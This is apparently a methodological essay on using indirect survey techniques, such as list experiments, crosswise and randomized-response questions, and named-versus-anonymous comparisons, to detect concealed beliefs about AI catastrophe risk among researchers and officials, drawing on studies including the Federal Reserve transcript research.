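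Jerke, Johann and colleagues (2020), in *Handle with Care*, compared indirect methods with direct questions. Their survey reached 15,972 academics at 236 universities in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, with a response rate of 11.3%. They randomly assigned people to answer direct questions, a long list, a short list or crosswise questions about two kinds of misconduct. One was self-plagiarism, meaning submitting the same results to several journals without saying so. The other was manipulating data to confirm a research question, which about 95% of respondents said they would feel uncomfortable admitting.

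The table gives the estimated share of academics who had done each, with standard errors in brackets.

| Method | Self-plagiarism | Data manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 3.0% (0.3) | 1.5% (0.3) |
| List experiment | 2.2% (1.7) | −3.3% (2.0) |
| Crosswise model | −7.1% (2.5) | 9.0% (2.5) |

The list estimate for data manipulation is negative, though the true share cannot be. It is within sampling error of zero, but it is significantly lower than the direct estimate, so using the list clearly did not lead more academics to confess. Respondents may have undercounted on the longer list, as Russians seem to have done.

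The crosswise estimate for data manipulation is six times the direct one. Jerke and colleagues suspect false positives, although the more-is-better assumption would count the higher estimate as a success. Random answers from about 15% of respondents would be enough to turn a true rate of 1.5% into an estimate of 9%, and the crosswise model has produced estimates nearly as high for organ transplants, which hardly anyone has had.

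Carelessness cannot explain the self-plagiarism result, however, because it should have raised that estimate too. The harmless statement may have caused the error. When Jerke and colleagues tested their questionnaire, the usual questions about birthdays made academics suspicious, so the researchers instead asked whether respondents had attended more than four conferences in the past year. They estimated from a separate group's answers that about 33% had. If the true share among the people answering the crosswise question had been 30%, the same answers would have given a self-plagiarism estimate of about +2% instead of −7%.

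Some academics may also have realized that it was slightly safer to say that both statements or neither applied to them, because most innocent people would say so. If a few innocent conference-goers also chose that answer for safety, the estimate would have fallen below zero.

Jerke and colleagues advise researchers to avoid both methods or use them with care. They note that their respondents were highly educated, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain the failures. This makes it less likely that AI researchers would do better just because they are good at mathematics. Fraud may also have been too sensitive a topic for any question format to work, since proven fraud can end a career. That problem may be smaller for opinions about AI, which rarely end careers.

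### What an indirect survey could add

Indirect methods work least well for rare behaviour, but concern about AI is much more common. An indirect survey could ask researchers whether they think AI has at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or something similarly bad. The fourth AI Impacts survey suggests that about half would say "yes" when asked directly.

Random answers pull an estimate towards 50%, so they would do little harm here. Suppose that 59% of researchers really hold this belief, 51% admit it when asked directly, and 14% answer a crosswise question at random. If the others answer it honestly, the crosswise estimate will be about 58%. Random answers could not have caused the rise from 51%. A wrong figure for the harmless question could still distort the result, so a private die roll, which has known odds, would be better than a guess about conferences.

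The available samples are large enough to make such a test worthwhile. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. If a survey of that size asked half the researchers the direct question and the other half a crosswise question with a 25% chance of a harmless "yes", it would have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of about 8 percentage points. In the example above, a bias of that size would arise if about one in seven of the researchers who hold the belief denied it. A list experiment that split respondents the same way could reliably detect only biases of about 14 points or more.

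Even a clear difference between the indirect and direct estimates would show only the net effect of some researchers hiding alarm and others hiding doubt. Comparing researchers who receive money from safety-minded funders with those who don't might separate these effects, but each group would have far fewer respondents. If the two estimates were close, widespread concealment in one direction would be unlikely, at least among researchers who answer surveys.

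A randomized comparison of anonymous and named answers would also suit academics, because researchers can invite them by email without asking their universities. Answering by name would be closer to the situations in which academics have most reason to be careful, such as speaking on a conference panel or applying for a grant. The comparison would not solve the problem of full inboxes like Mitchell's, or of sceptics who share Dietterich's view of the question.

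## What could they show about government officials?

Government officials are probably the hardest of the three groups to survey about AI risk. Few people at any one institution work on the subject, and many of them have to defend a policy they did not choose. No indirect study of their beliefs about AI appears to exist. The best evidence on whether officials speak differently when outsiders can find out comes from the US Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates, whose members learned in 1993 that the public might read what they had said in private meetings.

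### Who officials answer to

An elected politician answers to voters, party leaders and donors. Saying that AI could kill everyone may lose a senator votes or gain her votes, depending on her state, so the politically safe answer varies by seat. Stating public positions is also part of her job, and an aide may fill in a survey sent to her office using her most recent public statement.

Appointees, such as a minister's adviser or the head of an agency, often keep their jobs only while the person who appointed them is satisfied, so they could be dismissed for a frank answer that contradicts the government.

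Career civil servants are harder to dismiss in many countries, but their superiors can still pass them over for promotion. Many also work under rules or customs that discourage them from sharing personal views on policy, so they may skip a question about AI catastrophe even if they have nothing to hide. Researchers could check this by asking about a dull subject too, such as parking charges. If a civil servant skips both questions, her refusal to answer the one about AI is only weak evidence that she is concealing a belief about it.

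### When the government has a firm line

Suppose a president says on television that the dangers of AI are exaggerated and that his government will not slow the technology down. Press officers repeat his words, a director in the commerce department puts them into a strategy paper, and an official on the director's staff copies them into replies to letters from the public. That official knows, without being told, which answer the president would prefer to almost any survey question about AI risk.

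Staff who agree with the president's statement know about it too, so it doesn't show how many of them disagree with him. Some probably took the job because they liked the policy, and others may never have thought about it. If 10% of the department say anonymously that AI could cause a catastrophe, the share who believe it may well be 10%.

The safe answer for an official to give can also vary within one government. Staff at a public body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities may feel they should sound worried, because the body's budget depends on AI risk being a concern.

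### Randomized response among bureaucrats

Researchers have used indirect methods to study corruption among officials. In *Understanding Off-the-Books Politics*, Gingerich (2010) applied randomized response to the public bureaucracies of three South American countries. To study what makes corruption more likely as well as how common it is, he combined randomized response with a statistical technique that compares people who were similarly likely to be exposed to a possible cause. A researcher could use the same approach to study whether working closely with AI companies changes what officials privately believe.

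In Gingerich's computer simulations, randomized response did better than direct questions when samples were moderate or large. But Gingerich had to choose how often the simulated officials lied and whether they followed the instructions, so the result holds only if real officials behave the same way.

*When to Protect*, a paper on the crosswise model, points out that researchers who give up precision to protect respondents usually assume that direct questions would produce badly misleading answers. That assumption is reasonable for bribery, a crime officials have an obvious reason to deny, but much less certain for opinions about AI.

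The loss of precision is worse in small institutions. Suppose all 100 members of a senate answer a crosswise question with a 25% chance of a harmless "yes", and 30 of them hold the belief. Even with no sampling error, the randomization gives the estimate a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 13% to 47%. A list experiment with typical control items would have a standard error of about 18 points.

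### The hidden transcripts of the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It has seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only 12 can vote at a time. The US president nominates the governors, and the Senate approves them. Regional presidents serve five-year terms, and the governors must approve their appointments.

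*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) describes how committee members discovered that there was still a record of what they had said in meetings. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. The staff actually typed up almost every word and kept a copy in an archive before recording over the tapes.

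The secret came out because Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's lack of openness, pressed it to explain how it could become more transparent. On 15 October 1993, during a conference call to prepare for a congressional hearing, most members learned that the transcripts existed.

The chairman, Alan Greenspan, opposed publication. He had warned Congress that members would stop testing half-formed ideas if outsiders could read them, and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". But the Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words would stay private with what the same members said when they expected publication.

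### Fewer objections after 1993

Ellen Meade read the transcripts of Federal Open Market Committee meetings from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member agreed with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. Voting members objected aloud 11.8% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents, according to the corrected figures for her article *The FOMC* (Meade 2005). The article originally reported 28% for spoken objections.

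Members therefore sometimes argued for one rate and voted for another. Meade suggests that they may have saved formal dissent for large disagreements, or wanted to support a chairman who had to defend the decision in Congress. Voting this way is hardly deceitful, since a member can prefer a higher rate and still think the committee should support the one it chose.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts to test whether publication made members more reluctant to disagree, and found evidence that it did. Their earlier working paper version (2004) reports the effect for both interest rates and the committee's "bias", its signal about future changes.

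*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) gives simple counts from Meade's data for voting members, leaving out 1993. The table's row for regional presidents is the total minus the governors.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 | −2% |
| Objections in discussion | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| – by governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| – by regional presidents | 31 | 22 | −29% |
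| Objected, then voted with Greenspan | 27 | 16 | −41% |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 | −63% |

Among members who objected aloud, the share who then voted with Greenspan hardly changed, from 56% before publication to 59% after. Publication seems to have made members less likely to object in the first place.

Swank and colleagues doubt that the later decisions were easier, because the Fed changed its rate twice as often in the second period and departed more often from standard formulas for setting it.

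### Longer speeches and fewer questions

Hansen and colleagues used software to analyse how members talked. Their main comparison covers the four years before the news broke and the four years after, for the 19 people who were on the committee at the time. In the part of the meeting where members debated what to do, the average member afterwards spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also used 45% more numbers. They seem to have replaced some of the conversation with prepared speeches, although the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions.

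Because other changes around 1993 could have affected the whole committee at once, Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans. They reasoned that members with less time at the Fed still had more of a reputation to build. Lawrence Roos, a former regional president, had made a similar point about any colleague who was "young, career-oriented" and had "a family to feed".

The newcomers did react more strongly. In the policy debate, a newcomer cut back on statements and questions more than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. The difference was 34% of the earlier average for statements and 52% for questions. But in the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, newcomers used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics than veterans. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publication made newcomers better prepared and more conformist.

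The evidence on dissent itself is weaker. The software learned from Meade's records which topics dissenters tend to raise, and estimated how likely each member was to agree with Greenspan. The estimated probability of agreement rose about 3.5% for newcomers relative to veterans, but showed no detectable change for the whole committee. When Hansen and colleagues used the recorded objections instead of the software's estimates, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant.

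### Why less dissent need not mean hidden beliefs

The real debate may have moved to discussions before the meetings. Greenspan had predicted that publication would lead to one-on-one talks beforehand. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later wrote that the chairman visited governors in advance to explain his views, and afterwards used a board meeting the day before for a "serious exchange of ideas". Regional presidents did not attend, which fits the much larger fall in objections among governors. A governor who raised objections with Greenspan beforehand and then agreed with him at the meeting had not concealed those objections from him.

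However, Meyer joined after the change, so his account cannot show that these talks were new. Private talks among governors also cannot easily explain the changes in how newcomers spoke, because Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they looked only at regional presidents.

Alternatively, members may have objected less because they had fewer objections. A member who studies the data for a week before a meeting may drop an idea she would once have tried out on her colleagues. Newcomers also gained influence over what others, especially Greenspan, talked about, which would be odd if they had merely learned to keep quiet.

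The newest analysis, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), covers 1970 to 2008 and uses a mathematical model to separate what members knew, what they preferred and how much they cared about their reputations. It estimates that publication increased conformity among governors but reduced it among regional presidents. The largest effect was that members suppressed their leanings towards higher or lower rates to look competent and unbiased. This is a form of concealment, but the paper estimates that it made members' recommendations more accurate overall. That result depends on strong assumptions, such as that some members know the state of the economy perfectly.

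If officials who work on AI behave similarly, one known to be alarmed might understate her worry to seem impartial, while a known enthusiast might overstate his worry. Their public statements would then differ less than their beliefs do.

The older transcripts are also an imperfect record of private belief. Greenspan and 17 others heard everything a member said, so the transcripts from both periods omit anything she hid from these colleagues. The comparison measures only the effect of adding an outside audience that would have to wait five years to read the transcripts.

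### Private remarks and direct surveys

People who meet officials sometimes report that the officials are privately terrified of AI, or privately think the danger is nonsense. Such reports are weak evidence, because officials may adjust what they say to suit the listener even in private. A minister may appear to agree with both a safety campaigner and a chip manufacturer, and each may leave convinced that they heard the minister's real opinion. Visitors are also more likely to repeat a startling remark than a dull one, and several articles about frightened officials may all be based on the same conversation. A reliable report is evidence of what one official said, but not of how many others agree.

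A direct survey of legislators or civil servants would be better evidence if the researchers report who filled in the form, how many people refused and whether the answers were anonymous. Background questions could identify officials even more easily than company staff, because a parliamentary committee on technology may have only 11 members.

An election that changes the government could provide a more revealing comparison, because many career civil servants stay in their posts and the new ministers may want to hear the opposite of what the old ones did. Researchers could survey the same civil servants before and after the change, with a random half answering anonymously and the rest by name. If only the named answers moved towards the new government's position, the civil servants would probably be adjusting what they say to suit their ministers. If both sets of answers moved, the civil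 servants might have changed their minds, or the anonymous half might not have believed that their answers were anonymous.

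## What should a survey of concealed AI risk beliefs ask, and how many people must answer?

Surveys about AI risk often ask for a probability, but a list experiment or a randomized-response question needs a statement that people can agree or disagree with. One candidate is "I think the chance of human extinction from AI this century is at least 10%." The wording determines what kind of concealment the survey can detect, and smaller amounts of concealment take more respondents to detect.

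### Turning a probability into a yes-or-no question

Asking whether people agree that the chance of extinction is at least 10% loses most of the information in their probabilities. Someone who believes 10% gives the same answer as someone who believes 90%. The question therefore detects misreporting only when the probability someone reports and the one she believes fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose every researcher who answers a direct question gives half the probability she believes. Those who believe 10% to 19% will reject a statement they privately accept. But a researcher who believes 60% and says 30% will agree either way, so the survey will miss her misreporting.

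The threshold should be set where an honest answer becomes awkward. If a researcher's colleagues consider 10% respectable and 50% eccentric, she has no reason to hide an estimate of 10%. A survey with a 10% threshold would therefore find little concealment, even if many people were hiding much higher estimates. Surveyors could ask a pilot group which figures would surprise their colleagues. They could also try several thresholds on separate random groups, but three thresholds would need three times as many respondents.

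Round-number thresholds can also cause problems. The median answer in AI Impacts' fourth survey was 10%, so many researchers may give exactly that answer. If one question says "at least 10%" and the other says "more than 10%", only the first counts these researchers, and that difference alone could create a large gap between the direct and indirect results.

Vague wording can create a gap between anonymous and signed answers even when nobody lies. An engineer may take "AI could be dangerous" to mean that danger is conceivable when she answers anonymously, and that it is likely when she has to sign her answer. If all staff do the same, and 60% agree with the first reading and 20% with the second, the gap is 40 points. Questions that specify a number, a date and a definite outcome leave less room for different readings. Even "from AI" needs care, because some people would include a virus that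 terrorists designed with AI's help and others would not.

In a list experiment, any such explanation has to fit inside the item. If only the people with the longer list read a separate explanation, the two groups differ by more than one item. If everyone reads it, the control group learns what the survey is about.

### Keeping the two versions alike

Blair and colleagues say that the difference between a direct and a list estimate measures sensitivity bias only under further assumptions. People must be equally likely to skip either question, and question order and differences in wording must not affect the answers. Both estimates must also come from the same people, or from two samples of the same population.

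The Mississippi abortion survey is a good model for the wording. *Sensitive Survey Questions with Auxiliary Information* (Chou, Imai and Rosenfeld, 2020) reproduces its scripts. The list item and the coin-toss question both ask whether the person voted "yes" on the "personhood" initiative in the same election.

The direct and indirect versions also need the same answer options. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers agree with the statement, 50 disagree and 20 have no opinion. If the direct version offers "don't know", 30 of the 80 people who give an opinion agree, which is 37.5%. If the indirect version has no such option and the undecided people treat the statement as false, its estimate is 30%. The missing option accounts for the whole difference, which could be misread as people exaggerating their worry when asked directly.

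### How many respondents each method needs

The table gives each method's standard error, in percentage points, when 30% of people hold the belief. The figure in brackets is the smallest bias that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting if a second group of the same size answered the direct question.

| People answering each version | Direct question | Forced response | Crosswise model | List experiment |
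|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 | 5.1 (17) | 6.9 (21) | 12.9 (37) |
| 400 | 2.3 | 3.6 (12) | 4.9 (15) | 9.1 (26) |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.3 (8) | 3.1 (10) | 5.8 (17) |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.6 (5) | 2.2 (7) | 4.1 (12) |

In the forced-response design, each person has a two-thirds chance of being told to answer truthfully, a one-sixth chance of being told to say "yes", and a one-sixth chance of being told to say "no". The crosswise question uses an unrelated trait that 25% of people have. The list experiment shows each list to half of its respondents, and its variance and covariance are the averages from Blair and colleagues' meta-analysis. The bracketed figures are 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between the two estimates, calculated with both estimates at 30%.

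By these figures, some studies would be too small to detect concealment. With 200 people answering each version, a list experiment could reliably detect only a bias of 37 points or more. If 30% of people hold the belief, under-reporting cannot exceed 30 points, so the study would probably miss the concealment even if all of them denied the belief. A crosswise question with 400 people per version could detect the bias only if about half or more of those who hold the belief denied it.

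A double list experiment would reduce the standard error at 400 respondents from 9.1 to about 6.4 points, which is still larger than the crosswise model's. Surveyors can also assign more people to the noisier question. With 2,000 people in total, asking about 640 directly and 1,360 with the crosswise question would lower the smallest detectable bias from 9.6 to 9.0 points.

Neither a larger sample nor a longer list reduces errors from careless answers. When people answer at random, an extra item raises their average total by half an item, however long the list is. *List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators* (Ahlquist, 2018) therefore appears to be mistaken in suggesting that the bias from random answers disappears as lists get longer.

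### When some people hide alarm and others feign it

Suppose 40 of 100 researchers hold the belief. Ten of them hide it, and ten of the other 60 claim to hold it because their colleagues expect them to. If asked directly, 40% would say they hold the belief, 30 truthfully and 10 falsely. A perfect indirect method would also give 40%, so a surveyor who compared the two results would conclude that the topic is not sensitive, even though a fifth of the researchers had answered the direct question falsely.

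In *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, Hatz and Randahl (2024) studied this problem with simulated list experiments. Each simulation had 2,000 respondents, a quarter of whom had the trait. One group wanted to hide having it, and in some simulations a second group wanted to hide lacking it. Everyone answered the list honestly.

The simple difference between the two lists' means still gave the right prevalence, but the estimated bias shrank quickly towards zero as the second group grew. The variant that asks people directly and uses the list only for those who say "no" gave estimates that were too high, because it accepts every direct "yes" as true. In the example above, it would count the 40 people who said "yes" and the 10 who were hiding the belief, for a total of 50%.

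Once the second group made up about a quarter of the sample, a standard test of the method's assumptions also consistently indicated a violation, although the lists had worked perfectly. Hatz and Randahl suspect that some researchers have abandoned sound experiments for this reason. This is a guess, because they know of no real survey that has shown statistically significant biases in opposite directions.

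One suggestion is to word the item so that it is sensitive for only one group. For AI risk, asking about a higher probability of extinction might achieve this. Someone on a safety team may feel she has to claim a 10% chance, but fewer teams would expect her to claim 50%. Most of the remaining misreporting would then come from people hiding alarm. However, fewer people hold the stronger belief, and careless answers distort estimates of rare beliefs the most.

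The other remedy is to analyse the groups separately, which requires more respondents. With 1,000 people answering each version, a crosswise study can detect an overall bias of about 10 points. If the surveyor splits them into two equal groups, the study can detect a bias of about 14 points within one group, and a difference of about 19 points between the two groups' biases. This also works only if the surveyor chooses the right groups. If each department contains the same mix of people hiding alarm and people feigning it, comparing departments will not reveal either bias.

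Statistical models that use respondents' characteristics make stronger assumptions, although they can seem to offer a cheaper solution. One popular model for list experiments assumes that anyone who counts every item on the longer list has the sensitive trait. Very few people give that answer in a well-designed survey, so a few careless answers can distort the result. Ahlquist found in simulations that this model was more sensitive to such errors than the simple difference in means.

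### Choosing a method to fit the motive

Bursztyn and colleagues advise researchers to choose a method based on whether respondents are protecting their material well-being, reputation or self-image.

For people with a material motive to conceal their beliefs, such as an engineer who could lose her job, they recommend the methods with the most credible anonymity. Randomized response is the traditional choice if respondents can follow the instructions, and a list experiment is a simpler alternative. For people protecting their reputation, such as an academic who fears that his colleagues will think him unscientific, they suggest list experiments or strong guarantees of anonymity. A strong guarantee is more practical for AI researchers because it avoids the noise that a list experiment adds.

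Neither would help an engineer who doesn't want to admit to herself that her work is dangerous. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest asking such people about others, or making the question more forgiving. A surveyor might begin with "Researchers give very different estimates of the danger from AI." They advise keeping such introductions under 25 words and avoiding moral language, but the evidence that forgiving wording works is mixed. Any such introduction should appear in every version of the survey, because otherwise it could itself cause a gap between the versions' results.

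They also discuss paying people for accuracy, but this needs an objective benchmark, which beliefs about AI lack.

This advice is a sensible starting point, but it rests mostly on reasoning about motives. The same review reports that randomized response has performed poorly in many studies with individual records. People may also have several motives, such as a civil servant who fears for both her promotion and her reputation.

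### A worked design

The following design would suit a large survey of AI researchers. It has 3,000 respondents, whom the surveyors randomly divide into three groups of 1,000:

- the named group answers directly, knowing that 200 other participants will see each person's answers and name;
- the anonymous group answers the same questions directly, without giving names;
- the crosswise group answers anonymously and indirectly.

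Everyone reads the same introduction and responds to the statement about a 10% chance of extinction. People in the crosswise group first toss a coin twice in private. They then say whether the statement and "I got two heads" are both true or both false ("same"), or whether only one is true ("different"). The chance of two heads is exactly 25%, so the surveyors don't have to estimate it, as they would with a question about birthdays. The surveyors use the crosswise model because unworried researchers might refuse to give a forced "yes".

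The crosswise model protects privacy only partly here, although Atsusaka and Stevenson (2020) say in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* that it protects privacy fully. If 30% hold the belief, someone who says "different" has a 56% chance of holding it, compared with 12.5% for someone who says "same".

Each group also responds to a placebo item, such as "I briefed the prime minister of Iceland about AI last month." Ostwald and Riambau recommend statements that are plausible but false for nearly everyone, and warn that absurd ones, such as claiming to teleport, may stop people taking the survey seriously. Atsusaka and Stevenson prefer a placebo that is as sensitive as the main item. But a sensitive placebo, such as a statement about losing a job for warning about AI, could remind people why they might want to lie, so a blander placebo seems safer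 here. The crosswise group tosses the coins again for this item.

The surveyors randomize the order of the two statements and the order of "same" and "different", because some careless people always choose the first option. At these odds, every 1% of respondents who always say "different" adds 1.5 points to an estimate that would otherwise be zero. Randomizing the answer order makes careless people's choices equivalent to random answers, which the surveyors can measure with the placebo.

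A random half of respondents then estimate what share of researchers at their institution would say they agree with the statement, and the rest estimate what share would truly agree. Bursztyn and colleagues describe earlier surveys that made this comparison and found little difference, which suggested that respondents did not expect much misreporting. If AI researchers predicted 25% for the first question and 40% for the second, that would suggest they think their colleagues hide alarm, though they could be wrong.

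The last question asks respondents whether the people they work with would prefer them to agree or disagree with the statement. Surveyors can use the answers to separate people with a reason to hide alarm from those with a reason to feign it, a difference that job titles may not reveal.

Before collecting data, the surveyors publish how they will interpret each result. "Higher" and "lower" in the table mean that the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

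| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Crosswise placebo above 15% | Too many errors to draw a conclusion from the crosswise group |
| Crosswise higher than anonymous direct, after correction for the placebo | More people hide the belief than feign it, even anonymously |
| Crosswise lower than anonymous direct, after correction for the placebo | More people feign the belief than hide it, even anonymously |
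| Anonymous direct higher than named, with similar refusals | People hold back when others can see their names |
| No significant differences | No large net bias, but opposite biases may cancel |

A placebo estimate of 15% would mean that about 30% of people had answered at random. Atsusaka and Stevenson cite earlier crosswise studies in which 12% to 30% of people did so.

Hatz and Randahl also recommend publishing the expected differences between subgroups in advance. Here, the crosswise figure should exceed the direct one mainly among people whose colleagues would prefer them to disagree. A surveyor who chose the subgroups after seeing the results could probably find two departments with opposite biases by chance.

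The comparison of named and anonymous answers is the most precise part of the design, because both groups answer directly. It could detect a gap as small as about 6 points, compared with about 10 points for the crosswise comparison. Recruiting 1,000 people for each group would be difficult. At the 10% response rate of the latest AI Impacts survey, the surveyors would have to invite 30,000 researchers, about 10,000 more than AI Impacts did. With 600 people in each group, the smallest gap the crosswise comparison could detect would rise to about 12 points.

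### Testing a gap between 30% and 45%

Suppose 30% of the anonymous group agree with the statement and the crosswise estimate is 45%.

The difference has a standard error of 3.5 points and a 95% interval of about 8 to 22 points, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain it. With only 200 people in each group, the interval would run from just below zero to 30 points. If a list experiment with 400 people were compared with 400 direct answers, the interval would be wider still, from −3 to 33 points.

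Careless answers could matter more, but three-quarters of the crosswise group would have to answer at random to raise the estimate from a true 30% to 45%. If 30% answered at random, the estimate would rise only to 36%.

This conclusion depends on how common the belief is. If the direct figure were 5% and the crosswise estimate 20%, the gap would still be 15 points, but a third of respondents answering at random could produce it. Atsusaka and Stevenson reanalysed published crosswise studies and found that many would show no significant difference from direct questions unless fewer than 20% of respondents had been careless.

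People might also misreport their coin tosses. If they reported heads 65% of the time, as in the Mississippi survey's practice round, 42% would claim two heads instead of 25%. A true figure of 30% would then look like 44%, an error almost as large as the gap.

The placebo item can detect this. If people misreported their tosses that badly, about a third of the crosswise group would appear to have briefed the prime minister of Iceland. Suppose the placebo estimate is only 8%. If random answers caused it, 16% of people answered at random, and the corrected estimate for the belief is (45 − 8)/(1 − 0.16), or 44%. The correction is the same if false reports of two heads caused it, so the gap is still 14 points in either case.

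The correction assumes the same errors on both items. It also estimates the belief only among people who answered carefully, and those who answered carelessly may have different views.

Some unworried researchers might deliberately inflate the result, but they would presumably also do so in the anonymous direct group. Each 1% of respondents who did this would then widen the gap by only half a point. They would have to make up 30% of all respondents to create a 15-point gap, which would mean that nobody who agreed with the direct statement was sincere.

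Concealment is then the best remaining explanation. If nobody feigned the belief, 44 of every 100 researchers held it, and 14 of those 44, about a third, denied it. If some did feign it, more than 14 must have hidden it.

The preregistered subgroups provide a further test. Suppose 60% of each group say their colleagues would prefer them to disagree with the statement, and 40% say their colleagues would prefer them to agree. The result might look like this, before correction for the placebo:

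| Answer that colleagues would prefer | Anonymous direct | Crosswise | Gap, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | 20% | 45% | 25 (16 to 34) |
| Agree | 45% | 45% | 0 (−11 to 11) |
| Everyone | 30% | 45% | 15 (8 to 22) |

This pattern would be strong evidence of concealment, because the gap appears only where people have a reason to hide alarm. Random answering could explain the first subgroup's gap only if more than 80% of that subgroup answered randomly. Some people in the second subgroup might still be feigning worry, since its interval is wide enough to include a 10-point bias.

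If the gap were instead about 15 points in both subgroups, concealment from colleagues would be a less convincing explanation. Respondents might have been hiding their beliefs from someone else, such as an employer or a funder, or they might have made a mistake on the crosswise question that they did not make on the placebo.
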